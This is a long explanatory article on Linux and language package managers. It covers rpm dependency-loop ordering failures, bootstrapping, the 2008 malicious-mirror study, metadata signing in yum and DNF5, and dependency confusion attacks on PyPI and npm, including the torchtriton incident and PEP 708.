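Many scriptlets are shell scripts and need `/bin/sh`, which comes from the `bash` package. `bash` in turn needs glibc, the C library. If rpm installs `bash` before glibc, the next shell scriptlet fails with the message "failed to exec scriptlet interpreter /bin/sh: No such file or directory". The message is misleading because the missing file belongs to glibc. Orion Poplawski recorded the system calls in a failed Fedora installation that Goffe (2023) reported in *POSTIN scriptlet dbus-common*, and found that `/bin/sh` was present but glibc was not installed.

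The consequences depend on when the scriptlet fails. In the logs of that installation, packages whose scriptlets failed before their files were in place were not installed. Others had a scriptlet fail afterwards, so their files were on the disk but the setup step had not run.

A machine already in use usually has older copies of `bash` and glibc to fall back on, so the same order may do no harm there. The known failures mostly involve empty systems, such as a blank disk during installation or a newly created build environment. One tester of the Fedora release in Goffe's report avoided the fault by installing the previous release and then upgrading.

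Debian's package manager, dpkg, unpacks packages and configures them in separate steps, so a package's files can be present before its scripts run. Matilainen (2015) confirmed that rpm does not separate these steps and cannot postpone scriptlets. When dependencies form a loop, rpm picks a likely installation order but cannot guarantee that it is correct.

### The bash and libtermcap loop

In Red Hat Linux 7.0, released in 2000, `bash` and the terminal library `libtermcap` required each other. RPM describes a test with eight packages, the minimal set for that release. rpm installed them when the files were listed in one order, but when the list was reversed it stopped with the error "loop in prerequisite chain: libtermcap bash libtermcap".

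The packages and their requirements were identical in both runs, but the old ordering code was sensitive to its starting point, and it happened to break the loop in the first run but not in the second. Version 4.0.1 of rpm replaced that code with the topological sort from the first volume of Donald Knuth's *The Art of Computer Programming* and introduced the qualifiers. Marking the requirement for a shell as `Requires(postun)` fixed this loop, because a requirement that applies only after a package's removal doesn't affect the order of installation.

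The new sort considered more requirements and so exposed more loops. RPM's developers found eleven more pairs in Red Hat's releases, including the kernel and the scripts that start the system. They judged that none of these requirements mattered for the order of an upgrade and made rpm ignore them by name.

### The coreutils and pam loop

rpm still had a similar fault nine years later. Resare (2009), in *package install reordering broken for certain input orders*, investigated why mock, a tool that creates clean build environments, could not set one up for Red Hat Enterprise Linux 5. `coreutils`, which holds basic commands such as `cat` and `rm`, and `pam`, which handles logins, depended on each other. rpm installed `pam` 50th and `coreutils` 59th. The scriptlet in `pam` failed because it called `cat`, `rm` and `install`, which were missing.

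`pam` had declared that its scriptlet needed `coreutils`, but this version of rpm treated all requirements in a loop alike. It deleted requirements until no loop remained, and which ones it deleted depended on where it started. Resare found that about 0.5% of random input orders triggered the fault. At that rate, a test of ten random orders would miss the fault about 95% of the time, but a build system that creates environments all day would hit it regularly.

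Resare submitted a patch that stopped rpm from deleting `Requires(pre)` and `Requires(post)`, and also suggested sorting packages alphabetically before ordering them. Sorting would not have prevented rpm from breaking dependency loops in the wrong place, but any given set of packages would then have failed either every time or never.

Florian Festi of Red Hat closed the report in 2013. The patch fixed this case but failed when a loop consisted entirely of `Requires(pre)` dependencies, because rpm then had no dependency left to cut. Later versions of rpm used completely rewritten ordering code, but Red Hat did not backport it to release 5 because a change in behaviour might have caused other problems.

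### Loops of a hundred packages

The rewritten code takes the qualifiers into account, and the documented failures now depend mainly on the size of the loops rather than on input order. Live images of Fedora's development version stopped working properly in November 2018 because a central service, the D-Bus message system, did not start. The `dbus-daemon` scriptlet needed tools from `systemd` to enable the service, but rpm had installed `dbus-daemon` first, even though the package declared `Requires(post): systemd`. The image had still built without stopping. Williamson (2018), in *dbus-daemon not enabled on live images due to package install ordering problems*, first suspected libsolv, the library behind DNF's solver, but DNF leaves ordering to rpm.

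The largest loop had 147 members in the image for Fedora Workstation, the main desktop edition, and 243 in the image for the KDE desktop. In Matilainen's experience, rpm can cut loops of up to about 60 to 80 packages, and anything over 100 "is almost certainly going to go wrong somewhere". In the Workstation image, the order went wrong after a change to `fedora-release` moved a provided name that `setup` requires to a new provider. `setup` is one of the first packages installed on any system, so the new provider's own requirements pulled much of the desktop into the early part of the installation.

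The failure that Goffe reported blocked the beta of Fedora 40 in early 2024. It came from a loop of 105 packages and a name that three packages provided instead of one. The `filesystem` package contains a directory that belongs to the user group `mail`, and rpm's tools turn this ownership into a dependency on the name `group(mail)`. The `setup` package had always supplied that group, but the mail servers `postfix` and `cyrus-imapd` had recently started to declare it too. When `postfix` was in the transaction, rpm matched the name to `postfix` and tried to install it before the basic directories. Matilainen thought this was probably because rpm prefers packages built for the machine's own processor type, whereas `setup` works on any processor. The maintainers of the two mail servers removed the duplicate declarations.

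### How redhat-release broke EPEL builds

The third main failure involved Red Hat Enterprise Linux 10.1, released in November 2025. EPEL, a Fedora project that builds extra packages for Red Hat's system, had just started to use this release for its builds. Every build for ppc64le, the architecture of IBM's POWER servers, then failed while setting up its environment. In the log that decathorpe copied into *EPEL 10.1 ppc64le buildroot broken*, a scriptlet from `crypto-policies` could not run `/bin/sh`.

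Carl George first suspected a damaged copy of Red Hat's packages, but downloading them all again changed nothing. George then reproduced the error with DNF alone, outside the build system, and pointed the builds back at a snapshot of CentOS 10 as a stopgap.

According to Red Hat's *mock chroot initialization fails on RHEL 10.1*, the cause was a new build of `redhat-release`, a small package that identifies the operating system, rather than the shell or `crypto-policies`. The new build required a recent version of rpm because it carried a signing key for post-quantum cryptography, and Red Hat wanted to prevent users from installing the key with an rpm that could not handle it. But `redhat-release` is one of the first packages installed on an empty system, and the new requirement greatly enlarged the dependency loop around it. On other processors rpm still found a workable order. George did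 not know why ppc64le was different.

George considered three remedies:

- `Requires(meta)` kept the version requirement and removed it from the ordering. Builds worked again.
- A conditional requirement, which demands the newer rpm only if rpm is present, did not help. The build environment includes DNF, so rpm was in the transaction anyway. rpm's ordering code also counts the first half of an "if" requirement without checking the condition.
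- A conflict with older versions of rpm should have worked too, because rpm leaves conflicts out of the ordering. George did not test it.

EPEL deleted the faulty build of `redhat-release` from its copy of Red Hat's packages and changed its download script to delete it again after each update. A new build later fixed the fault.

### The argument over refusing a loop

In March 2026 the same error appeared on AlmaLinux 10, after Dirson added one package to the standard set and this changed a pair of dependencies. rpm installed `bash` 43rd, ran the scriptlet from `crypto-policies` next, and installed glibc only 48th. In issue 4141 in rpm's tracker, *Requires(pre) should propagate along dependency graph*, Dirson (2026) proposed that when a scriptlet requires a package, rpm should also treat that package's own dependencies as scriptlet requirements.

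Matilainen closed it the next day because the AlmaLinux package set contained a loop that rpm could not resolve and only the distribution could fix. The flaw on rpm's side was that it does not show loops by default. When Dirson asked whether rpm was silently breaking a loop instead of refusing an impossible task, Matilainen agreed and said rpm had always done so, "which doesn't make it right". However, the rpm of 2000 did stop at the `bash` loop. Matilainen added that change is hard because loops are everywhere in distributions and rpm can often resolve them harmlessly, but that rpm "should really bail out" when two or more packages in a loop have `pre` requirements.

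One reason to refuse is that the current errors point to the wrong package. The error in the EPEL log was for `crypto-policies`, and George had to trace the problem back to `redhat-release`. An error that listed the loop would reach the people who assemble the package set, possibly before they publish it. Continuing the installation can also produce a system that looks complete but is not, like Fedora's images without a message service. Resare argued in 2009 that packagers who create circular scriptlet requirements "should suffer as early as possible".

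The argument for leaving the behaviour alone is that most loops do no damage. Tikhonov, a Red Hat developer, counted 81 in the upgrade of a single Fedora Workstation. If rpm had refused them all, the upgrade would have stopped with an error, and the user could not have repaired the packages. When Teschl (2002) complained in *rpm fails with exit code 0* that rpm reported success after finding a loop, the rpm developer Jeff Johnson replied that "a dependency loop is not a failure", because rpm ignores the plain requirements in the loop and honours those that scriptlets need. That holds for many loops, but not for one in which every requirement belongs to a scriptlet.

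Matilainen's narrower rule avoids much of this objection, because the counts of 47 and 81 cover all loops and nobody has published a count of the impossible ones. But the rule could make rpm refuse a harmless loop, since packagers sometimes declare scriptlet requirements they don't use. In 2018, for example, `fedora-release-server` had `Requires(post): systemd` but no `%post` scriptlet. A check for loops made up only of scriptlet requirements could also miss the failure that Dirson reported, because the link from `bash` to glibc is a plain requirement.

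A third option is to install every package in the loop before running any of their scriptlets. Johnson (2018) described this approach in *Make sure all dependencies for scriptlet are installed before executing them*, along with its drawback that it adds uncertainty about when a scriptlet will run. It would have helped `pam`, whose scriptlet ran after its files were in place, but would do less for `crypto-policies`, whose failing scriptlet has to run before rpm installs the package's files.

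Showing loops by default would be a smaller step, but Tikhonov's list of 81 loops ran to 2,880 lines, and administrators could miss the one that matters in a warning that long. For now, they can use rpm's `--deploops` option, and Matilainen confirmed that newer versions of DNF can pass the same request to rpm. RPM (2026) published the release notes for rpm 6.1.0 on 20 August, and they list no change to how rpm handles loops.

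### Cycles at build time

Cycles also arise when packagers build packages from source code. A build needs other packages, such as compilers and libraries. If A needs B to build and B needs A to run, nobody can build A without already having a copy of A. A ticket for Fedora's packaging committee describes this as common, and often the cycle exists only because A uses B in its tests or to produce its documentation.

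When packages A and B each need the other to build, packagers break the cycle by bootstrapping. They first build a reduced A, with the tests, documentation or an optional feature turned off. They use it to build B, and then build A again in full.

In April 2020 Fedora had to rebuild `cryptsetup`, its disk encryption software, for a new version of the json-c library. `cryptsetup` and `systemd` each need the other to build. On 16 April, *Add bootstrap option to break circular deps on cryptsetup* (Esser, 2020) gave the `systemd` package a bootstrap switch that lets packagers build `systemd` first, then `cryptsetup`. Five days later, *Disable bootstrap build* (Esser, 2020) turned the switch off so that the next `systemd` build would be complete.

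Fedora now uses a common bootstrap switch for whole groups of packages. When Fedora moved to Python 3.15, about 3,900 packages needed a rebuild, and quite a few of them needed two builds, according to Surma and Hrončok in *Python 3.15*. For this, ksurma (2026), in *Side tags for Python 3.15 (Fedora 45)*, requested a separate area of the build system where the switch was always on. Previously the team had turned it on and off by editing the packages one by one. The rebuilt packages joined Fedora's development branch on 9 June 2026.

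### Where outside code can enter

A circular dependency among packages that rpm is installing is a problem with installation order, and does not by itself let in a package from an outsider. DNF chooses the packages and their repositories before rpm looks for loops, and breaking a loop changes only the order of installation. Even when rpm matched `group(mail)` to the wrong package in Fedora 40, that package was Fedora's own and was already in the transaction.

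Build cycles need more care because someone has to supply the first working copy. A distribution can start from its own earlier build if it has one. If it doesn't, as can happen with a new compiler, the packager has to use a binary from outside. A draft of Fedora's packaging rules allows this for the first build only. It then requires the packager to discard the outside binary, rebuild the package entirely from source, and never release the bootstrap version to users.

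Python's installer, pip, routinely uses outside binaries to break dependency cycles. Red Hat's *build your python dependency trees source with fromager* (2026) gives the example of the numerical library numpy. Building numpy from source requires the build tool setuptools, and building setuptools from source requires setuptools itself. Even when a user tells pip to compile everything, it breaks this cycle by downloading prebuilt copies of the build tools from PyPI. An organisation that wants to build all its software from source therefore still starts by running binaries that someone else built.

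## The 2008 study of malicious mirrors for yum and other package managers

Most of the rules DNF's solver uses come from repository metadata. In the libx example, the metadata listed `libx` as a requirement of `app` and listed the packages that provide it, and the solver could not check either entry. In 2008, Justin Cappos, Justin Samuel, Scott Baker and John Hartman of the University of Arizona studied what happens when an attacker supplies the metadata.

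*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers. Eight were the most popular on Linux, including yum, Debian's APT and openSUSE's YaST. The others were Stork, which the researchers had built, and the BSD ports system. The study assumes an attacker who can answer a package manager's download requests but has no signing key. The attacker has old copies of genuine packages and can exploit flaws in some of them, but knows of no flaw in any current version. All ten were vulnerable to this attacker.

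### A fictitious company with five official mirrors

Most free distributions serve some or all of their users through mirrors, which are copies of the distribution's repository on servers run by individuals, companies and other organisations. Each distribution lists its official mirrors, and some send users to them automatically.

The researchers invented a company and an administrator, rented a server for $200 a month, and offered it as a mirror to CentOS, Debian, Fedora, openSUSE and Ubuntu, which all accepted it. According to an anonymous draft of *A Look In the Mirror*, Fedora's process was fully automatic, and users began connecting to the mirror within minutes. CentOS and openSUSE added it the day they received an email about it. Debian asked for a few more details and listed it within a day. Ubuntu took about four weeks, but only because of an internal delay.

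The University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* reports that thousands of machines, including military and government computers, contacted the mirrors. The researchers served only genuine files and tested the attacks on their own systems.

To estimate the possible damage, the researchers logged requests to their CentOS mirror for 13 days and combined the log with a year's history of CentOS packages, which included 58,165 versions. They assumed that the attacker could exploit 25 of those versions. If the clients used a package manager with yum's weaknesses, the mirror could have compromised every client that installed a package from it. That was about four times the roughly 900 clients at risk with Portage, Gentoo's package manager, which checked signed metadata for each package. A single signature covering the whole index cut the number to under 500, and also checking that the index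 was current cut it to zero. They concluded that a mirror costing $50 a week could compromise between 150 and 1,500 clients a week.

These figures come from a model that left out any extra protection a distribution had added. The researchers picked the vulnerable versions at random because they knew of no good data on which ones attackers could exploit. The figures for the stronger package managers are upper limits, because old packages mostly endanger first-time installations and the log did not show whether a client was installing a package for the first time or updating it.

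### Signing packages and signing metadata

The ten package managers differed in which files they checked for a signature, which stops being valid if anyone changes the file.

An RPM repository has three layers. The packages contain the software and embedded metadata. The package metadata is a copy of the embedded metadata from every package, and the resolver reads this copy. The root metadata, a small file that yum calls `repomd.xml`, lists the locations and hashes of the package metadata files.

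Yum checked signatures only on packages. It used the repository's metadata to resolve dependencies and choose packages, then downloaded those packages and checked their signatures. The signature on `app` covered the metadata embedded in the package, but yum never compared this with the repository's copy. Yum could therefore verify that `app` was genuine even though the repository had given a false list of its dependencies.

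APT and YaST checked a signature on the root metadata. The root metadata contains hashes of the package metadata, which contains hashes of the packages, so one signature protects all three layers from changes.

| What carries the signature | Package managers | What an attacker without a key could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | Pacman, ports, Slaktool | Supply packages of their own making |
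| Each package | yum, urpmi | Write false metadata and offer any mix of old, genuine packages |
| The package metadata | Portage, Stork | With Portage, offer a mix of old packages; with Stork, hold back updates |
| The root metadata | APT, APT-RPM, YaST | Offer the whole repository as it stood on an earlier date |

Old root metadata still has a valid signature, and no package manager that checked such signatures compared dates, so an attacker could serve outdated metadata. An attacker could also keep serving the current metadata indefinitely, so that a machine never saw the next security fix. The study calls this a freeze attack. All ten package managers were vulnerable to it and to endless downloads. On Fedora and Ubuntu, an endless download could fill the disk, which stopped logging and mail and corrupted databases.

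The researchers recommended using both root metadata signatures and package signatures. Package signatures are still needed because a user who gets a single package file from outside the repository has no other practical way to verify it. When the researchers added root metadata signatures to Stork, the overhead was 2 to 5 per cent.

### Three attacks on dependency resolution

Most package managers refuse to replace an installed package with an older one, so an attacker who can only offer old packages has to wait until a user installs something new. An attacker who can also falsify metadata does not have to wait. The University of Arizona's *Other Attacks* describes three ways false metadata can mislead a resolver.

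Suppose a user of yum in 2008 asks for `app`, and a malicious mirror supplies the metadata. The mirror can falsely state that `app` requires `old-viewer`, a genuine package with a known security flaw. The resolver then has an extra rule, "not `app`, or `old-viewer`", and adds `old-viewer` to the transaction. The researchers call this an extraneous dependency. It causes no error and only makes the list of packages to install longer. The mirror can add the same requirement to every package, so any installation or update could bring in the flawed one. It can also add a huge number of requirements, and most package managers would download all those packages before checking any signatures.

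The mirror can instead state that `app` requires a name that nothing provides. The rule becomes "not `app`", and yum reports an unresolved dependency, which looks like an ordinary mistake by the packager. Yum never downloads `app`, so it never checks the signature. An attacker can use this to keep a security update off a machine. In the technical report *Package Management Security*, Cappos, Samuel and colleagues add that one extension made yum try another version of the package, possibly an older one with a flaw.

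False metadata can also list a package as providing names it does not provide. If the metadata for `old-viewer` lists `libx`, the rule for `app` becomes "not `app`, or libx 1.4, or libx 2.0, or `old-viewer`", and the resolver chooses according to its preferences. Yum's preferences at the time ignored who had made a package. The researchers call this attack "provides everything". It can also affect packages from other repositories, because the mirror only has to supply a package that appears to meet one of `app`'s requirements, not `app` itself. In DNF5, an administrator can reduce this risk by giving the trusted repository priority.

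In each of these cases, the resolver correctly finds a set of packages with no missing requirements or conflicts, or correctly reports that there is none, but it works from the attacker's false description of the repository. Libsolv's complete search would not have helped, because it would have started from the same false description as yum's step-by-step search.

### What a malicious package still needed

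If yum was checking package signatures, it also checked them on packages added by false metadata. An attacker could therefore make a machine install genuine packages, including old ones with known flaws, but not the attacker's own program unless it was signed with a key the machine accepted. A machine that did not check signatures could be made to install an unsigned program.

Cappos and colleagues found that yum's handling of keys weakened this protection. Yum kept all accepted keys in one list, and each was valid for any package. A user who accepted the Apache project's key to install its web server would also accept a compiler signed with that key, without any notice. Yum could also look for a missing key at an address in the repository's configuration, often on the same server as the packages, and prompt the user to accept it.

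### The distributions' objections

openSUSE (2008) responded that the researchers' summary had raised false alarms. YaST did not downgrade packages automatically, openSUSE's own servers delivered the metadata while mirrors delivered only packages, and YaST checked signatures on both.

The point about downgrades is the weakest because it does not cover packages installed for the first time, and a machine can miss a security fix without downgrading anything. Cappos and colleagues agreed that central delivery of the metadata gave significant protection against malicious mirrors, but not against an attacker on the network who impersonated openSUSE's servers. openSUSE accepted that a mirror could send a package that never ended, and planned to fix this in its next release.

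CentOS supporters objected more strongly. In *Comments on "Study: Attacks on package managers"* (2008), on the Linux news site LWN, the commenter dag- wrote that the study showed no insight into how yum worked on CentOS, and asked whether the researchers wanted attention. As one of its defences, CentOS automatically checked for outdated mirrors. Cappos replied that this catches negligent administrators but not malicious ones, because a web server can send different files to different visitors. The researchers believed they could identify the checking machines in their own mirror's log, and Cappos offered to share the addresses privately.

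With CentOS, each request could also go to a different mirror. According to the paper, this made it harder to present a consistent old copy of the repository, but false dependencies still worked.

Debian users in the same discussion pointed out that Debian's security fixes came from its own servers, so a mirror could not hide them. Cappos agreed that this protected most users with default settings. It did not help when the security server was unreachable, or when an attacker on the network imitated it, which was possible because the connection did not use HTTPS. Some tools for choosing a fast mirror also removed the security server from the user's configuration.

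### Signed metadata, metalinks and The Update Framework

Fedora's developers soon planned two defences. *YUM security issues* (Domsch, 2008) lists them as seven steps that came out of a meeting with two yum developers. Fedora would sign `repomd.xml`, and yum would check the signature. Fedora would also publish metalinks over HTTPS, and yum would verify the server's certificate.

A metalink is a list of mirrors together with the size and hashes of the current `repomd.xml`. The machine gets the metalink from Fedora's own server, downloads `repomd.xml` from any mirror, and checks the file against the metalink. If a mirror changes a dependency, the hashes no longer match and yum rejects the metadata. The same check detects a mirror that offers an old copy.

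Two days before Domsch's message, in the same *YUM security issues* discussion, Cappos (2008) had suggested that a machine should also refuse metadata older than the newest it has already seen, even if the older copy is within the permitted age. For example, if the limit is a week and the machine has downloaded yesterday's metadata, it should not accept metadata from five days ago.

According to the Fedora Project's *YumMetalinks* (2008), yum could read metalinks by November of that year but did not yet validate HTTPS certificates. An attacker on the network could still have posed as Fedora's server. The page also warns that a repository could become unusable if a mirror fell more than a week behind.

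*Package managers still vulnerable* (Samuel and Cappos, 2009) reports that yum could now check signed root metadata, but that the distributions using yum did not yet sign it. YaST's developers said that openSUSE 11.1 would protect against old and frozen metadata. Debian had started work on protecting against old metadata, and Gentoo was planning to sign its root metadata. Neither yum nor APT had dealt with endless downloads. Red Hat Enterprise Linux used no public mirrors and had quickly fixed a fault in its use of HTTPS.

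In 2010 Samuel and Cappos, working with two developers of the Tor anonymity network, published the design behind The Update Framework (TUF), a specification that any software updater can adopt. TUF divides the signing among several keys. One key signs the list of available files, another signs a snapshot that fixes which lists belong together, and a third signs a short-lived statement of which snapshot is current. A root key, which its owners can keep offline, determines which keys are valid for each job. The statement's expiry date exposes a freeze attack, and the snapshot prevents an attacker from mixing files from different dates. TUF can also limit a key to particular names, which yum's list of keys did not allow.

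### What DNF5 checks today

DNF5 has separate settings for the two kinds of signature. Both are off in the program itself, but distributions supply their own configuration:

| Setting | What DNF5 checks | Program default | Fedora 41 | Amazon Linux 2027 (preview) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `pkg_gpgcheck` | Packages from a repository | Off | On, since December 2024 | On |
| `repo_gpgcheck` | The repository's root metadata | Off | Off; Fedora publishes no signature | Off; Amazon publishes a signature |

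Many configuration files use the older option `gpgcheck`, whose scope depends on a third setting, `gpgcheck_policy`. Under `legacy`, the default, `gpgcheck` covers only packages from repositories. Under `full` it also covers metadata, and under `all` it also covers package files that the user installs directly.

The policy setting goes back to *RFE* (Gompa, 2017), a feature request. It pointed out that openSUSE's zypper has an option with the same name that covers both packages and metadata, and that zypper checks both by default. A DNF developer first rejected the request because it would break compatibility with yum. In 2019 Gompa revised the proposal to make `full` the program's default and leave `legacy` to the distributions' configuration, but DNF5 itself defaults to `legacy`.

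Leaving the choice to distributions caused a gap in Fedora 41. Fedora had turned package checks on in its configuration for DNF 4 but not for DNF5. fanyt+fedora (2024), in *DNF has no default enabled gpgcheck setting*, reported that DNF5 installed a package from a newly added repository with only a warning that it had skipped the check. DNF5's developers wanted Fedora to fix this in its configuration, and Fedora released the fix within a week. In the Fedora Project's *Enforcing signature checking by default* (2026), Matilainen proposed that rpm itself should refuse packages without a verified signature, with Fedora 45 as the target. This would add a second check when a package manager skips its own, but only for packages, not for metadata.

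Fedora's decision not to sign its metadata has been controversial for years. In Red Hat Bugzilla's *yum repo metadata is not verified*, Dennis Gilmore said in 2015 that metalinks had made signatures unnecessary, while Petr Spacek called metalinks a "poor man's solution". In a 2021 Fedora Project mailing list thread, Gompa accused the infrastructure team of having "stonewalled" for almost a decade. According to another message in the thread, a mirror could withhold updates from metalink users for at most three days.

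A signature would add little for a machine that gets its metalink directly from Fedora. In Fedora Discussion's *Fedora 41 repo_gpgcheck=1 not working*, a defender of the current arrangement said the one exception was copying a whole repository from an untrusted source for local use. A signature stays with the copy, whereas a metalink's protection depends on contacting Fedora's server. A signature would also help if an attacker took over that server but not the signing key.

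Amazon signs its repository metadata but leaves the signature check off because of how DNF5 handles keys. DNF5 keeps metadata keys separate from package keys and prompts the user to accept each one. Amazon Web Services' *Repository metadata signing in AL2027* warns that an unattended update cannot respond to the prompt, so DNF5 assumes no and the check fails. Because Amazon's configuration also turns on `skip_if_unavailable`, DNF5 then skips the repository, prints "Nothing to do" and reports success. The machine misses its updates, as it would in a freeze attack. Amazon advises administrators to have automated commands accept the key in advance and to search the output for the verification error.

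Even with both checks on, a signature on the metadata shows only who published it and that nobody has changed it since. Cappos and colleagues argued in their technical report that developers should sign the metadata for their own packages, because the people who run a repository do not know whether the metadata is correct. If a developer uploads a package with a harmful dependency, the repository will copy the dependency into its metadata and sign it. A signature also would not stop a stranger's package that has the same name as a private one, because the public registry's metadata describes that package accurately.

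## Dependency confusion in PyPI and npm since 2021

The attacker in the 2008 study had to run a mirror or get between a machine and its repository. PyPI and npm accept packages from anyone, so an attacker there may only need to publish a package under a name that somebody expects to come from another source. In February 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan showed that this often worked. Automated build systems at large companies had fetched Birsan's public packages while installing dependencies, because the packages had the same names as the companies' private ones.

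### What Birsan found and how companies responded

Birsan's research covered npm, Python's installer pip and Ruby's installer gem. CPO Magazine's *Researcher Hacks 35 Major Companies In A Mock Supply Chain Attack* reports that he breached more than 35 companies, including Microsoft, Apple, PayPal, Shopify, Netflix, Yelp and Tesla. According to AppleInsider's *Researcher breaches Apple, Microsoft, and others with installer attack*, his code compromised several machines on Apple's internal network.

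Birsan notified the companies, and many paid bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. The bounties totaled more than $130,000, according to Willison's blog entry *10th February 2021*. The largest was $40,000, according to Laptop Mag's *Someone hacked into Apple, Microsoft and PayPal*.

The companies then had to repair their own configurations, one code repository or build at a time, according to *Repojacking exposed private repositories through supply-chain compromise*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks. The entry lists "negligence" as the closest category of cause, because somebody had misconfigured the package manager or the build tools.

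That category arguably understates the installers' role in the problem. Stufft (2023) points out in *PEP 708*, a formal proposal to change how Python tools find packages, that every defence then available required users to take extra steps, so most would stay vulnerable even if they had heard of the attack.

### How the highest version wins

Python users call a source of packages an index. When a build at the company from the earlier examples requests the private `glyph-set`, now at version 1.4, pip works roughly as Stufft describes:

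1. It lists every file for `glyph-set` on all the configured indexes.
2. If the user has supplied hashes, it drops the files that don't match them.
3. It drops files made for other operating systems or other versions of Python.
4. It passes the rest to the resolver, which takes the best match, whichever index it came from.

The best match is normally the highest version that the other packages allow. If a stranger has published `glyph-set` 9.0 on PyPI, the build installs 9.0. Requiring exactly version 1.4 would exclude that release, but a stranger could also publish a version 1.4 under the same name.

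A participant in the Python forum's discussion thread *PEP 708* traced the rule to an assumption in pip's original design that all indexes are equivalent and pip should choose the newest package in the pool. This works well when the indexes are mirrors. It fails when they belong to different people, because no authority assigns names across all of them. The name `spam` on PyPI and the name `spam` on a company's server are separate names, but pip treats them as one.

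Refusing to combine indexes would also cause problems, because some indexes exist to supply extra builds of PyPI's projects. Piwheels, for example, compiles Python packages for the Raspberry Pi. Stufft therefore argues that neither "always merge" nor "never merge" can be the right rule.

Other language package managers had the same weakness. *Preventing Dependency Confusion in PHP with Composer*, published by Packagist, which operates PHP's main registry, describes how a public package with the same name and a higher version number can replace an internal one. The npm client normally requests a package from a single registry. Confusion arises in npm when a machine requests a private name from the public registry, or when a company's own server merges private and public packages before responding.

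By default, DNF repositories have equal priority and cost, and DNF chooses among them by the same rule as pip. When it picked libx 2.0 for `app`, it had no more information than pip about whose `libx` the user wanted. DNF users can override the rule by setting repository priorities, but pip still has no such setting.

### The torchtriton package, December 2022

PyTorch is a widely used machine learning library whose developers publish nightly test builds on their own package index. In 2022 the Linux builds depended on a package named `torchtriton`, which was also on that index. The developers had designed the index for use with PyPI, which supplies the other dependencies, but nobody had claimed the name `torchtriton` on PyPI.

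Somebody uploaded a malicious `torchtriton` to PyPI. According to PyTorch, people who installed its Linux nightly build with pip between 25 and 30 December 2022 got this package instead of the real one. PyTorch learned of it on the afternoon of 30 December. It did not affect the stable releases.

The package contained a program that collected the machine's name, the username, environment variables, SSH keys and up to 1,000 files from the user's home directory, and sent them to an outside server. The program ran only when code imported the `triton` module, which PyTorch does not do by default, so some people who installed the package probably lost nothing. An RPM scriptlet would have run during installation.

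PyTorch attributed the incident to PyPI taking precedence over other indexes. As Stufft describes it, pip has no such preference and installs the public copy when it looks like the better match, so reordering the indexes in pip's settings would not have helped.

PyTorch removed all nightly packages that depended on `torchtriton` and renamed the dependency to `pytorch-triton`. It also registered a dummy package under the new name on PyPI and asked PyPI's security team for ownership of the old name. Users had to uninstall the affected packages and clear pip's cache, which could still hold copies.

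The incident also weakens the case for blaming negligence, because these users had combined two indexes as PyTorch intended and had not made a mistake with a private server.

### Scopes and reserved names

npm's main defence is the scope, a prefix that belongs to one account or organisation. If the company owns the scope `@billing`, only accounts it has authorised can publish `@billing/glyph-set`. An administrator can also configure npm to fetch everything in that scope from the private registry.

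npm did not begin with scopes. Sonatype's *Why namespacing matters in public open source repositories* contrasts it with Java, whose developers adopted prefixes based on internet domain names early on. npm added scopes after useful names started to run out. Packages without a scope remain valid, so a company with hundreds of old private packages has to rename them and change every project that requires them. PyPI's names have no equivalent prefix.

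A scope prevents outsiders from publishing packages under its name, but it does not help if an attacker can publish as its owner. On 1 June 2026, an attacker published malicious versions of more than 30 packages in Red Hat's `@redhat-cloud-services` scope, which stole passwords and keys. According to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, the attacker had compromised a maintainer's account, and the packages passed every automatic check of their origin.

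Without scopes, a company can register its private names on the public registry before anyone else does, as PyTorch did. This is easy for one name but tedious for hundreds, and it makes the names of the company's internal packages public. It also works only for names that somebody knows to reserve, which excludes names that language models invent.

PyPI discourages empty placeholder packages but sometimes allows them for good reasons. One participant in the PEP 708 discussion thread held several package names for Fedora-related projects for years, until those projects took them over.

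If a placeholder package is empty, someone who forgets to configure the private index will install it and see a success message. The thread's participants considered making the placeholder fail with a helpful error, or yanking it, which marks the release for installers to ignore but keeps the name taken. Deleting the project would free the name for anyone to claim.

### A single index, or several in a fixed order

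pip's `--extra-index-url` option adds an index to the pool, while `--index-url` replaces PyPI altogether. A company can use the latter to direct every machine to one server that it controls, which supplies the private packages and passes on approved public ones.

If the server pools the private and public versions of a package and offers the highest, it applies the same rule as pip, and the company remains exposed to the same attack. The server needs a rule for each private name, and participants in the PEP 708 thread described setting up such a server as fairly heavyweight. The defence also fails on any machine that lacks the setting, such as a new employee's laptop.

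Another approach is to search the indexes in a fixed order. uv, a newer Python installer, checks the additional indexes before PyPI and stops at the first one that has the package. In the example, it finds `glyph-set` 1.4 on the private index and ignores the stranger's 9.0. This resembles giving one DNF repository priority over another, but uv does it by default. The Python tools Poetry and PDM also let users prioritize indexes.

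As in DNF, the drawback is that if the preferred index has an old copy of a public library, uv takes it and may miss a security fix on PyPI. Enough uv users wanted pip's behaviour that the developers added an option to restore it, called `unsafe-any-match`. uv can also tie a package to one index, but each user has to configure this.

pip's developers planned index priority in 2026, but retrofitting it is awkward. People can list indexes on the command line, in a requirements file, in a configuration file and in an environment variable, and pip combines these in an order fixed in its code. One objection in the forum's discussion of *PEP 766*, a proposal to define index priority for all Python tools, is that users would have to contort their settings to make that built-in order match the one they want.

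### PEP 708 and why Python rejected it

PEP 708 would have made pip and other installers report an error when they found the same package name on two remote indexes, unless the user had chosen an index for that package or the indexes declared that the two projects were the same.

The operator of an index could declare that a project on it "tracks" one elsewhere, as Piwheels might. A project's owner could list alternate locations, but installers would accept the list only if every index that held the project listed the same locations. Otherwise, a stranger could claim that their project on PyPI extends a private one.

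Had this rule been in force in December 2022, pip would have found `torchtriton` on two unconnected indexes and refused to install either copy. A stranger could still have made the nightly build unusable until PyTorch or its users resolved the name conflict, but the failure would have been visible and no files would have been stolen.

The following table compares the rules when a trusted source has `glyph-set` 1.4 and a stranger has put version 9.0 of it in another configured source.

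| Installer and settings | Rule | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| pip with an extra index | Highest version from any index | 9.0 |
| DNF5 with equal priorities | Highest version from any repository | 9.0 |
| DNF5 with the trusted repository preferred | Preferred repository, even if its version is older | 1.4 |
| uv with default settings | First index that has the name, PyPI last | 1.4 |
| An installer following PEP 708 | Stop if unconnected indexes share the name | Error |

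Python's packaging community accepted PEP 708 provisionally in 2023. Final acceptance required working versions in PyPI, in at least one other index and in pip. PyPI added its part in 2024. The developer who wrote it also started on the pip version but ran out of time and funding.

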